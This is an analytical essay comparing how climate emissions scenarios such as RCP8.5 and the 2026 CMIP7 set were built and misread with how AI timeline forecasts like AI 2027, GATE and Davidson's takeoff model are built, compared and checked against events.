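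Emissions that high require several things to go badly at once. In RCP8.5, population grows quickly while incomes and technology advance slowly. Coal use rises about five-fold by 2100 (6.5-fold according to Hausfather), partly because people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short, and carbon dioxide emissions triple. This seemed less strange in 2011 than it does now because, as McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck*, emissions had just risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries.

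To prevent misreadings, the RCP designers chose an even number of pathways, so that none would be the obvious middle one, and wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of them. Hundreds of papers still called RCP8.5 "business as usual".

Hausfather traces this largely to a delay. The four pathways were a stopgap until the SSPs were ready, but the SSPs came out in 2017, about five years late. Until then, RCP8.5 was the obvious choice for climate scientists who wanted to show a world without climate policy, because it was the only one of the four that assumed none. The founding paper also called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", and other people dropped "high-emission". Keywan Riahi, the paper's lead author, meant that it was at the high end of the business-as-usual range, and later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

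*A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reefs, makes this small mistake. It applies the label to RCP8.5 because that pathway includes no further attempts to cut emissions, which is also true of many baselines with much lower emissions.

People also misread the 90th percentile as a 10% chance. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains that this is wrong because the teams that wrote the underlying scenarios never designed them to be equally likely. If a team with a coal-heavy model had published ten more variants of its run, RCP8.5 would have dropped to a lower percentile even though the world's prospects hadn't changed.

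SSP5-8.5 replaced RCP8.5 in 2017. It reaches the same forcing in 2100 but assumes a very different society, with low population growth and very fast income growth. Only one of the five SSPs could produce emissions that high. Detlef van Vuuren, who coordinated the RCPs, told Hausfather that a forcing of 6–7 watts per square metre was more likely, because many more combinations of population, growth and energy use produce it. For illustration, if a scenario needs three independent inputs to be high and each has a one-in-four chance of being high, the chance that all three are high is one in 64.

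### Critics and defenders

In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5 and called the scenario's return to coal "exceptionally unlikely". In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome, though they did not object to studying it as a worst case.

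The same year, Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of its path, and that it also best matched the emissions expected by mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on land-use emissions, which are hard to measure, and that fossil fuel emissions were already below the path.

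Cumulative emissions over 15 years are also a weak test. If emissions grow by 2% a year on one path and 1% on another, the totals differ by only 7% after 15 years but by 77% after 95. A close match in the early years therefore doesn't show which path the world is on. Since then, according to McSweeney and colleagues, emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways.

Other defences of RCP8.5 don't require it to be likely. Strong warming stands out from natural variability, so physical scientists can detect its effects more easily. Planners also need to consider bad cases. In a 2026 Carbon Brief interview, *Prof Detlef van Vuuren*, van Vuuren says he wants the Dutch government to consider more than the best guess when it decides how high to build the dikes. Warming could also release extra carbon from soils and forests, so lower human emissions might still lead to a similar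 forcing. When researchers ran climate models with the emissions behind RCP8.5 and used them to calculate the concentrations, the forcing in 2100 averaged 8.75 watts per square metre instead of 8.5.

### The seven scenarios of 2026

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emission trends. They described seven replacements, using placeholder figures. The final emissions data became public on 1 September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the seven through a simple climate model:

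| Scenario | What happens | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3 °C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then fast cuts to net zero | 2,566 | 2.8 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then gradual cuts | 1,757 | 2.3 °C (1.7–3.3) |
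| Low | Warming probably stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 °C (1.3–2.7) |
| Very low | As little overshoot of 1.5 °C as is plausible | 310 | 1.6 °C (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-negative | More overshoot, then large-scale carbon removal | 384 | 1.7 °C (1.2–2.5) |

Kikstra, Högner and colleagues (2026) report in *CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions set and probabilistic climate outcomes* that seven IAM teams produced about 90 candidate scenarios. Each of the seven final scenarios comes from a different model, as the SSP markers did. The final emissions figures are well below the placeholders. Pielke (2026) calculates in *The Retreat Continues* that fossil fuel emissions to 2100 in the High scenario fell by about a fifth, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes.

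The new set has no baseline without climate policy, the feature that had made RCP8.5 a default. Van Vuuren and colleagues also say that High is not business as usual and that Medium is not the "most likely" scenario. Pielke expects some researchers to use High as a baseline anyway. The warning about Medium is at least as easy to ignore, because Medium has a neutral name and extends current policies.

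High is meant to be "as high as plausible", which rules out SSP3-7.0, the next highest of the old scenarios, as well as SSP5-8.5. Pielke writes that the team declared both implausible. The paper's statement names only SSP5-8.5, but his reading follows from the final numbers, since SSP3-7.0 has 5,140 billion tonnes of emissions over the same period, a third more than High. High is still an extreme case, and assumes the world burns considerably more fossil fuel than its known reserves. Van Vuuren and colleagues defend this by noting that estimates of undiscovered or currently uneconomic deposits are larger still.

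"Implausible" applies to the emissions in SSP5-8.5, not to the warming that people associate with it. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* says that warming in the High scenario could still exceed 4 °C by 2100 if the climate is more sensitive than expected. By 2150, the scenario's forcing would be similar to that of the old RCP8.5 in 2100.

### Correction or progress?

In May 2026, Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that RCP8.5 was "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC replied that it neither produces nor owns the scenarios. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes much climate regulation, made a more detailed case in *RCP8.5*, blaming the scenario for misinforming many costly regulations. Pielke thinks that tens of thousands of studies now need to be carefully reconsidered.

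Several scientists involved in the new scenario set see the retirement of RCP8.5 as a success. In *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, King (2026) credits climate action. Chris Smith, another co-author of the April paper, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future".

In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) accept part of both readings and try to measure the progress. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7 °C more warming by 2100 than current policies do, while the average of the baselines in the IPCC's 2022 database leads to about 0.7 °C more. They count only the 0.7 °C as progress, because the remaining 1 °C was never likely.

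They call the true figure unknowable. Their method averages a collection of baselines, which treats them as equally likely futures. This is the same mistake as reading the 90th percentile as a level with a 10% chance of being exceeded. But two independent estimates from before the 2015 Paris Agreement support the average baseline by coming close to it. Without new policy, the International Energy Agency expected warming of 3.5 °C and the research project Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6 °C.

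Past emissions, rather than policy or technology, explain part of the fall at the top of the range. Van Vuuren told Carbon Brief that emissions had followed a medium path for 15 years, so even a new scenario with growth as fast as in RCP8.5 would stay below the old one. He doesn't regard this as good news, because the world is closer to 1.5 °C of warming than in 2010 and the new set no longer includes a scenario that avoids overshooting it.

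Van Vuuren also rejects the word "wrong", saying that a driver who allows for traffic jams and then arrives on time made no mistake by considering them. This is a good defence of the people who designed RCP8.5, but not of those who told the public to expect that scenario. How much their studies are affected depends on how they used it. An estimate of crop losses at 3 °C of warming is still useful however the world reaches that level, but a claim that those losses will arrive by a certain decade unless governments act has to be revised with a new date.

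### The dispute over probabilities

Fewer people might have mistaken RCP8.5 for the expected future if its designers had given it a probability. Researchers had argued about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios ten years before RCP8.5 existed. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 emission scenarios, and the team behind them declined to say which were more likely. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001) that policymakers can't judge a risk without some idea of its probability. If the experts offer none, users will make up their own, probably by treating all the scenarios as equally likely.

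The 2026 set shows the problem with weighting scenarios equally. Three of its seven scenarios keep warming in 2100 below 2 °C, so a reader who did this would conclude that the world has a 43% chance of doing so, and that the average outcome is 2.3 °C. But there are three low scenarios because the designers wanted to study different ways of meeting the Paris goals. If they had included only High, Medium and Low, the same reader would get a 33% chance and an average of 2.7 °C.

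Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had worked on the 2000 scenarios, answered Schneider in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain future* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and nobody can rerun the twenty-first century. Population, income and technology also depend on one another and on what people choose to do. A probability estimated by a panel of experts would therefore seem more precise than it was and obscure how much is unknown.

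The objection about repetition is weaker than the one about choice. People give useful odds on elections, each of which happens only once, and others can check over many such forecasts whether events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. But if a government asks how likely high emissions are, the answer depends partly on what the government does after hearing it.

Some calculations still need probabilities. The social cost of carbon is an average over possible futures, so each future needs a weight. The American government gave equal weight to the five scenarios it used, much as Schneider had feared. In 2022, Rennert and colleagues replaced them with a larger set and weighted each pathway by its estimated probability.

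Van Vuuren and colleagues cite this work but assign no probabilities, because doing so requires subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share. They also don't need probabilities for the scenarios' main purpose, which is to provide climate models with emissions inputs.

They refuse to assign numerical probabilities, but they still expect people to consider High and Very low less likely than the scenarios in between, and calling SSP5-8.5 implausible is also a judgement about probability. Without a number, a reader can't tell whether High has a 10% chance or a 0.1% chance, and a city planning a sea wall might treat those very differently.

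The probability estimates for RCP8.5 support both sides. Experts in one survey gave it a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, while Christensen and colleagues put the chance of exceeding its concentrations above 35%. The two questions differ somewhat, but a gap that wide suggests that Grübler and Nakićenović were right about false precision. But because Christensen and colleagues published a number, critics could trace it to its source, which they could not do with the label "business as usual". The source was a wide range for economic growth combined with too little attention to coal.

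### How people read AI 2027

The AI Futures Project made a stronger claim for *AI 2027* than the climate modellers made for RCP8.5. Its introduction describes the scenario as "our best guess" about what the impact of superhuman AI might look like. The scenario has two endings. The group thought the one in which the company keeps racing was the most plausible continuation. It wrote the other to show what it thought was the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point.

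Many readers took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027, and *The New York Times* called the scenario a "forecast" in its headline. In November 2025, the group clarified in a note on the website that 2027 had been its modal year, the single most likely one, and that its members' median estimates were somewhat later. Daniel Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was later.

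When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year (the mode) can fall well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with no later year above 9%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 26%. This forecaster could honestly set a scenario in 2027 while thinking that AI will probably arrive later.

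A scenario's whole plot is less likely to be right than the date it gives. If a plot has ten turning points, each with an 80% chance given everything before it, the chance that all ten happen is 11%. Such a plot may well be more likely than any other equally detailed one, so "best guess" is a fair description, but a reader who takes this to mean that the whole plot will probably happen has misunderstood it.

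The confusion also distorted how people saw later changes to the forecasts. By late 2025, Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", two years later than his median at publication. Anyone who had mistaken the year in the title for his forecast would have seen a three-year shift. By November 2026, the group's filtered model runs were again giving earlier dates.

RCP8.5 and *AI 2027* went wrong in similar ways, although this is an inference that neither scenario's creators make. RCP8.5's designers attached no likelihood to it, and readers supplied their own. The AI Futures Project stated probabilities, but readers had to look beyond the title to find them.

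### What a default setting claims

A public model's default settings amount to a claim, whether or not its builders intend one. The default run is the first result users see, and many will never change the settings. GATE's developers don't believe its default growth of 23% in 2027, but a journalist who runs the model with its default settings will see that number without their doubts. RCP8.5 also became a default, because it was the only pathway of its kind.

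The builders could say whether the default is their best guess, a cautious case, or a set of values that makes the software run smoothly. The AI Futures Project does this when it reports results for "Lifland's median inputs", since the label shows whose beliefs the inputs reflect.

Even when the inputs are honest estimates, a run with every input at its median may not give the median result. Suppose a takeoff has three consecutive stages, each with a median length of two years and the same chance of ending in the next month however long it has already lasted. A run with median inputs takes six years. But a long delay in one stage can add far more time than a short stage saves, so the median for the whole takeoff is 7.7 years, and the chance of finishing within six is only about 34%. A default run built this way therefore finishes too early, even if the forecaster is right about every stage.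 Showing the distribution from a few thousand runs with randomly drawn inputs, instead of a single curve, avoids the problem.

### Do vivid stories seem more likely?

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, but can make it seem more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a 1982 test on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both an invasion and a suspension, but its average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for suspending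 relations that they hadn't thought of themselves.

Granger Morgan and David Keith applied this research to climate scenarios in *Improving the way we think about projecting future emissions of greenhouse gases* (2008). They argued that detailed storylines make people overconfident, because a reader absorbed in one route to high emissions forgets the others. The same probably applies to *AI 2027*, which runs month by month, with named AI systems and a spy plot. But Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters read only a sentence or two about events they had hardly considered, so we can't tell from that test how much a long scenario changes the mind of someone who already has views on AI.

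A rise in a reader's estimate isn't always a mistake. Someone who gave fast AI progress almost no chance because they couldn't picture how it would happen may be closer to the truth after reading a story that shows how. Detail also helps critics, because a claim about which safeguard fails in which month is easier to test and dispute than an abstract claim that AI might escape human control.

The remedy is to write more stories. *AI 2027* has two endings, but they split only after AI has become very capable, and in neither does progress stall until 2035. The set of climate scenarios at least varies the quantity that people most want to know.

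### Whether to state probabilities

AI forecasters state probabilities freely, and for their purposes this is mostly better than leaving them out. Their forecasts cover a few years, so others can soon check them. Probabilities also show where people disagree. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance of full research automation by 2030 and another gives 5%, they can look for the input that explains the difference, as the critics of *AI 2027* did with its growth curve. If both only called the outcome "plausible", they might not notice that they disagree.

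The climate modellers' caution partly applies to AI, because the speed of AI development depends on choices by governments and companies, some of which read the forecasts. A single probability mixes the forecaster's view of the technology with a guess about how those readers will react. Conditional probabilities separate the two. For example, a forecaster can estimate when AI will automate research if nobody restricts computing power, then make a second estimate assuming governments limit its growth. Karger and colleagues took this approach when they asked economists about economic growth with and without rapid AI progress.

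Climate scientists already give conditional probabilities for temperature. They assign no probability to the policy choices behind the Medium scenario, but Hausfather calculates that if emissions follow it, the physics gives around a 3% chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100. AI forecasters have no equivalent of the physics, so their conditional probabilities rest much more on judgement, and it is more honest to report a range from several forecasters than one person's figure.

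*AI 2027* suggests that a scenario's probability also has to appear where people will see it. A line under the title giving each forecaster's chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 would have been harder to miss than a discussion of medians elsewhere on the site. The climate team could do something similar for High without claiming much precision, for example by saying whether its members think the chance is closer to one in ten or one in a thousand.

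## Agreement between models and common sets of scenarios

Reporting a range of results from several models is more honest than reporting a single figure, but the width of the range doesn't measure how uncertain the future is. The best-known range comes from the 1,202 scenarios behind the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. The IPCC publishes their medians and percentiles, but the scenarios aren't a random sample from a known population, as the respondents to a poll are. Modelling teams sent in scenarios they had already published, which they had made to answer many different questions. Researchers call such a collection an "ensemble of opportunity", an ensemble being any set of runs from one or more models.

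*Using large ensembles of climate change mitigation scenarios for robust insights* (Guivarch, Le Gallic and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of ensemble unstructured. In a structured ensemble, a team varies the inputs of one model systematically, or several teams run the same few scenarios in different models. The results are easier to compare, but they still don't show how likely an outcome is, because modellers decide what to vary and can't include possibilities nobody has thought of.

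Failed runs also distort the statistics. Guivarch and colleagues point out that some ensembles contain scenarios for the strictest targets only from the most optimistic models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying below 2 °C costs 1%, 4% and 5% of GDP in three models, and that 1.5 °C is feasible only in the first, at a cost of 2%. The median cost is then 4% for the looser target and 2% for the stricter one, although the stricter target isn't cheaper in any model.

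Shared inputs make the range too narrow. Suppose that each model's error has one part that all the models share, for instance because they use the same population figures, and another part of its own. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one model's error, $\rho$ is the shared fraction of it and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\text{variance between models}=(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

$$\text{variance of the average's error}=\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

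The shared error shifts every model's result by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the differences between them, and adding models doesn't reduce it. If half the variance is shared, six models provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and a thousand provide slightly less than two. The old IAM projections of solar costs were all too high, so they had a large shared error.

### How much one model matters

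Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, recalculated the IPCC's headline figures after removing each model and each study in turn. More than 50 models had contributed scenarios to the database, but only 13 had any that passed the IPCC's checks, and four of those models supplied two-thirds of the scenarios that passed. REMIND alone supplied 41 of the 97 scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot.

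| Median of the 1.5 °C scenarios | IPCC | Without REMIND | All models weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in greenhouse gases by 2030 | 43% | 50% | 45% |
| Cut in coal use by 2050 | 95% | 83% | 83% |
| Cut in gas use by 2050 | 43% | 29% | 33% |
| Net-zero greenhouse gases | 2098 | after 2100 | after 2100 |

Governments wrote the 43% into the plan they agreed at the 2022 climate summit in Sharm el-Sheikh. REMIND lowers that figure because it cuts emissions more slowly than most other models at first and faster later. Removing REMIND's scenarios changes the median for coal as much as relaxing the target from 1.5 °C to 2 °C. As CICERO's *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations* points out, the headline figures could have been different if teams had submitted different numbers of scenarios.

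Removing either of the two models with the most scenarios hardly changes the median year in which carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, but this doesn't show that the models agree. Both of those models happen to be close to the median, while GCAM and several others give quite different years but have too few scenarios to move it. The models agree most firmly on when emissions peak, which is 2020 in almost every 1.5 °C scenario, but actual emissions have risen since then.

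There is no clear way to weight scenarios to correct for a lopsided sample, and the choice of weights changes the results. The median year for net-zero greenhouse gases is 2098 if every scenario counts equally, 2085 if every study does and after 2100 if every model does. Pollsters can correct a lopsided sample because they know what the population looks like, but nobody knows what the population of scenarios is, or whether it should include plausible futures that no team has modelled. Physical climate modellers can give more weight to models that reproduce past observations well, but IAM researchers have no agreed measure of performance.

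In *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026) propose weighting scenarios by relevance, quality and how much they differ from the rest. Their weights reduce the dominance of the biggest models and change the dates for net zero. The IPCC has already made such choices informally. For its 2018 report on 1.5 °C, it left 13 scenarios from one group out of its emissions statistics because their emissions were nearly identical. A formal method makes these choices visible, though an analyst still has to make them. Sognnaes and Peters would prefer the IPCC to report full ranges and explain which assumptions produce which results, and for most purposes this seems the better advice.

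### Separating the model from its assumptions

Sobol decomposition divides the variance of an ensemble's results among its causes. Suppose that model A has solar power supplying 10 units of energy under a weak climate target and 14 under a strict one, while model B has 30 and 34. The variance of the four numbers is 104. The average over the two targets is 12 for A and 32 for B, and these averages have a variance of 100, so the choice of model explains 96% of the total variance and the target 4%. Yet both models agree that the strict target adds 4 units. A large share for the model means that the models differ in their levels, but they may still agree on the effect of policy.

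Researchers have applied this method to the IPCC's scenarios, after resampling them so that each model and each level of warming counted equally. The climate target explains most of the spread in total emissions and fossil fuel use. The choice of model explains most of the spread for individual technologies, and about 60% of the spread in electricity use in transport, industry and buildings. One model's median biofuel use in transport in 2050 is 4 to 40 times that of the other models. The phase-out of coal power without carbon capture is therefore a fairly safe conclusion from the ensemble, but the mix of technologies that replaces it isn't.

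All other assumptions together, including economic growth, usually explain little of the variation in results. This doesn't show that growth hardly matters, because most of the scenarios use SSP2, the middle storyline, and so make similar growth assumptions. An input that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in results, however wrong it may be. Resampling the models doesn't correct for this.

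### Who writes the scenarios

The critic Roger Pielke estimates in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* (2026) that the scenarios for climate models come from perhaps 200 people at about 15 institutions. He counted 64 people who wrote the design paper for the 2026 scenarios or created the first dataset. Of the 29 who created the dataset, 16 work at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which develops MESSAGE, or the Potsdam Institute (PIK), which develops REMIND. Teams from these two institutes and the GCAM group also produce the scenarios of the Network for Greening the Financial System, whose members include 145 central banks and supervisors.

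Pielke objects that such an influential body has no published terms of reference, no open procedure for choosing members and no declarations of interest that he could find, though he alleges no wrongdoing. He has a point about the rules, and the panel that oversees the climate model comparisons asked in 2025 to discuss a mandate for the informal group that produces its datasets. His evidence for a closed circle is more mixed, since only a third of the 64 had co-written any of the papers behind the earlier scenario sets.

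The concentration extends beyond the 2026 set. Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024), in *Past peak prominence*, found that a small number of men in Western Europe and the United States dominate IAM research, and that the IPCC's summaries for policymakers have given this research a disproportionate amount of space, although its influence fell in the latest report. Pielke cites an example of what a narrow group may miss. In all 556 IPCC scenarios that a team of Indian researchers examined, average incomes in most of Asia and in sub-Saharan Africa were still below the world average in 2050. That may well turn out to be right, but a set that large could have included at least one scenario with a different outcome.

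Experience also matters, because a large IAM takes years to build and teams find their errors partly by comparing results with other experienced teams. *Beyond integrated assessments to understand climate impacts* (Chapman, Lamb and colleagues, 2025) reports a debate in which William Lamb of PIK called the models indispensable to the IPCC and finance ministries but warned that their concentration in a few institutions slows change and keeps out dissenting views. Rachel Warren of the University of East Anglia defended them as essential when modellers use them transparently, and asked for open data. The history of RCP8.5 supports both views. Some of its creators knew its weaknesses well and helped to retire it, but this took them fifteen years.

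Fujimori, Krey and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios*, attribute much of the concentration to funding. In a comparison project, several teams run the same scenarios in their own models. By the paper's count, such projects supplied 937 of the 1,336 scenarios for the IPCC's 2022 report. The European Union has funded most of the recent projects, and a team usually has to belong to the funded consortium to take part.

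One proposal would open model comparison projects to anyone with an integrated assessment model (IAM). Researchers would send an idea for a comparison to a central body, possibly the existing IAM Consortium. If that body approved the idea, the organisers would publish a draft protocol that outsiders could criticise before anyone ran a model. Teams would then submit their results for checks on consistency with historical data, near-term feasibility and simple arithmetic, such as whether the parts add up to the total. Detlef van Vuuren and Keywan Riahi, who led much of the earlier scenario work, co-wrote the proposal, so some insiders evidently share the critics' concern.

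Opening participation to more teams would cost more and take more staff time, and less developed models might lower the quality of the results. Governments support the equivalent body for climate models, but IAM teams have no such funding. Openness also wouldn't correct errors in shared inputs. If forty teams instead of nine run the same protocol with SSP2's population and income projections, the ensemble will include a greater variety of equations and people, but all forty will share any error in those projections.

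### How independent the AI models are

Agreement between AI models has the same weakness. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared dates from three models. Davidson's takeoff model, with newer data on computing and algorithms, gave the late 2020s or early 2030s for AGI. GATE gave 2034, and the project's own model gave 2032 for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone. The dates are within a few years of each other, but the models have a lot in common, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

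| Model | Source of its least certain input | Links to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Cotra's estimates of the computing needed for human-level AI | Epoch AI wrote the code |
| GATE | Cotra's estimates | Epoch AI built it, with ideas from Davidson's model |
| AI Futures | METR's time horizons, later also revenue and coding uplift | Models the growth of training compute, as the first two do |
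| Kwa | Mostly educated guesses | METR published it |

Davidson's model and GATE are the least independent pair. If training runs grow 3.4-fold a year and software improves 1.7-fold, effective compute takes about 2.6 years to grow 100-fold. So if Cotra's brain-based estimate of the required computing were too low by a factor of 100, both models' dates would be about 2.6 years too early, and the gap between them would not change. The AI Futures Project's model would be much less affected, because it infers the required computing from AI's performance on coding tasks instead of from the brain. Its agreement with either of the other two is therefore stronger evidence than their agreement with each other. But the model and its November forecasts both depend heavily on METR's data.

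The growth equations also share sources. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* traces Davidson's equations partly to a growth model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden examine what happens once AI can do all AI research. They acknowledge that their paper and an earlier one by Eth and Davidson both "draw heavily" on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. If both papers find that an explosion is plausible, that is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

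Citations are a poor guide to this kind of dependence, because a paper can cite a number in order to reject it. A paper depends on a number if changing the number would change the paper's result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, both from 2026, cite Davidson and Houlden's work and the takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, but the citations alone don't show that the papers' results depend on either source.

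*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and directed and checked by researchers, argues that forecasts have become more credible because surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. It calls these methods independent. They are more varied than two models that share a compute estimate, but people who bet on AI timelines can read the models, and everyone sees the same new AI systems. If one surprisingly good system shifts all three forecasts, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence, though it may be good evidence. The report also calls for outsiders to test influential AI models as severely as critics have tested climate models, and values structured disagreement above consensus.

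### A comparison on common inputs

Climate modellers find out why their models disagree by giving them the same inputs. AI modellers don't appear to have done this yet. The AI Futures Project's comparison lists the date each model gives under its own settings, so it can't separate the effect of the equations from the effect of the inputs.

Two models would be enough to start. Suppose model A gives 2030 and model B gives 2037. The teams then swap inputs, and A gives 2036 with B's inputs while B gives 2031 with A's. The inputs account for six years of the difference and the equations for one, so the teams should argue about the inputs. A swap could also reveal that two models agree only because their differences cancel out, as when one combines optimistic inputs with equations that make progress slow and the other does the opposite.

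Changes to both inputs and equations have moved the dates by years. Davidson's model gave 2040 with his original settings, and newer data moved that date roughly a decade earlier. The AI Futures Project moved its date for full automation of coding three to five years later when it replaced its *AI 2027* model, and it attributes more of that shift to better modelling than to new evidence.

Modelling teams need to agree on which event they are modelling before they can agree on common inputs. The RAND report cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date is 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two definitions sound similar. If each team chose its own milestone, a comparison of their AI models would mostly measure differences in definition.

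### Common scenarios for AI

The closest AI counterpart to the SSPs may be *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025) by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. CFG took the SSPs as one of its examples. It listed 25 factors that could shape AI's future and narrowed them to nine, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer is a year ahead of its rivals. Each factor is either true or false, which gives 512 combinations. CFG discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. The British government used the same general method for its AI scenarios for 2030.

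CFG publishes four of its reasons for discarding combinations. By this report's count, they remove 302 of the 512. Some deserve a second look:

- CFG rules out a race between the American and Chinese governments unless AI has already automated much of AI research. But governments could start a race because they expect that to happen.
- It rules out a clear front-runner together with a narrow American lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. Under CFG's definitions, a Chinese developer that was a year ahead would satisfy both conditions, so the rule removes that future as well.
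- It leaves out powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download) that nobody misuses on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy.

The last choice is reasonable for a planning exercise, but a reader who doesn't know about it could conclude that open models always end in disaster. CFG at least explains its choices, which lets critics restore what it removed. The yes-or-no factors also lose information. For example, the 1.7-fold acceleration that the AI Futures Project attributes to AI at Anthropic counts as "no", the same as no acceleration.

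The set of scenarios also draws on the models. Davidson, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Anson Ho of Epoch AI were among the experts. CFG took its upper limits for training runs from Epoch AI and the *AI 2027* project, and it measures the automation of research with a METR benchmark. A resemblance between one of CFG's scenarios and *AI 2027* is therefore weak evidence for either.

Studies based on the SSPs are comparable because they use the same population and income tables. CFG provides figures for the size of the largest training run and the score on METR's benchmark. A modeller could adapt the training-run figures for the AI Futures Project's model, which takes computing power as an input. GATE computes its own training runs, so it would need figures for the inputs to that calculation, such as the cost of chips or the compute needed for full automation. A scenario set can give people a common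 vocabulary, but it can't make their results comparable until it supplies inputs that several models can use.

Even with better tables, teams using the same inputs would share any errors in them, as they do with the SSPs. One remedy is to ask each team for two runs, one with the common inputs and one with its own best estimates. Comparing the first runs shows how the models' equations differ, and the second runs preserve whatever independent judgement the teams have. The second run probably needs protecting, because most climate modelling teams use a middle scenario like SSP2 once one exists.

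Slow updates would do even more damage in AI than they did in climate research. In 2025, GCAM still used SSP figures from 2013. CFG spent eight months on its scenarios and stopped adding material in April 2025, and it warns that a month or two can change the outlook substantially. During the work, it added a new ending to one story after Chinese developers released strong open-weight models. Climate researchers are now trying a faster method. *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways* uses a continuous, "live" process to collect scenarios published since the last IPCC report. A common set of AI scenarios could work in a similar way. The stories could stay in use for a year or two, while the organisers replace the input tables every few months and date them clearly so that readers can easily spot a study using old figures.

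## How AI models have fared against events

If a scenario gives dates and figures, people can later compare it with what happened. Researchers evaluate process-based IAMs in six main ways, and AI modellers have begun to use similar methods. The two fields use different terms, so the AI examples in the table are only the nearest matches.

| Method | How it works | Nearest AI example |
|---|---|---|
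| Hindcast | Give the model only past data and compare its output with what followed | titotal's check of how much faster *AI 2027*'s research equation made progress in 2025 than in 2022 |
| Near-term check | Compare an old projection with later events | The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* |
| Stylised facts | See whether the model reproduces broad historical patterns | Epoch AI's comparison of GATE's growth with East Asia's peak growth rates |
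| Simpler models | See whether a small model gives a similar answer | Kwa's model with 8 inputs instead of 33 |
| Model comparison | Put the same question to several models | The AI Futures Project's list of dates from three models |
| Sensitivity analysis | Change the inputs and see how far the results move | Davidson's thousands of runs with random inputs |

These tests can improve a model on four criteria: whether it suits the question (appropriateness), whether a reader can trace a result back to its assumptions (interpretability), whether users have reason to trust it (credibility), and whether its results help people who have a decision to make (relevance). A model can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, GATE is fairly easy to interpret because anyone can change its settings and watch the result, but that is no reason to believe its growth figures.

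Hindcasts are mainly useful for judging a model's credibility, and they are uncommon even in climate research. A model's projections can also match events by luck. IAM projections of emissions were too high after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, then too low as China burned more coal. They were close again once the 2008 financial crisis had cut emissions, even though the models had not become better at predicting crises.

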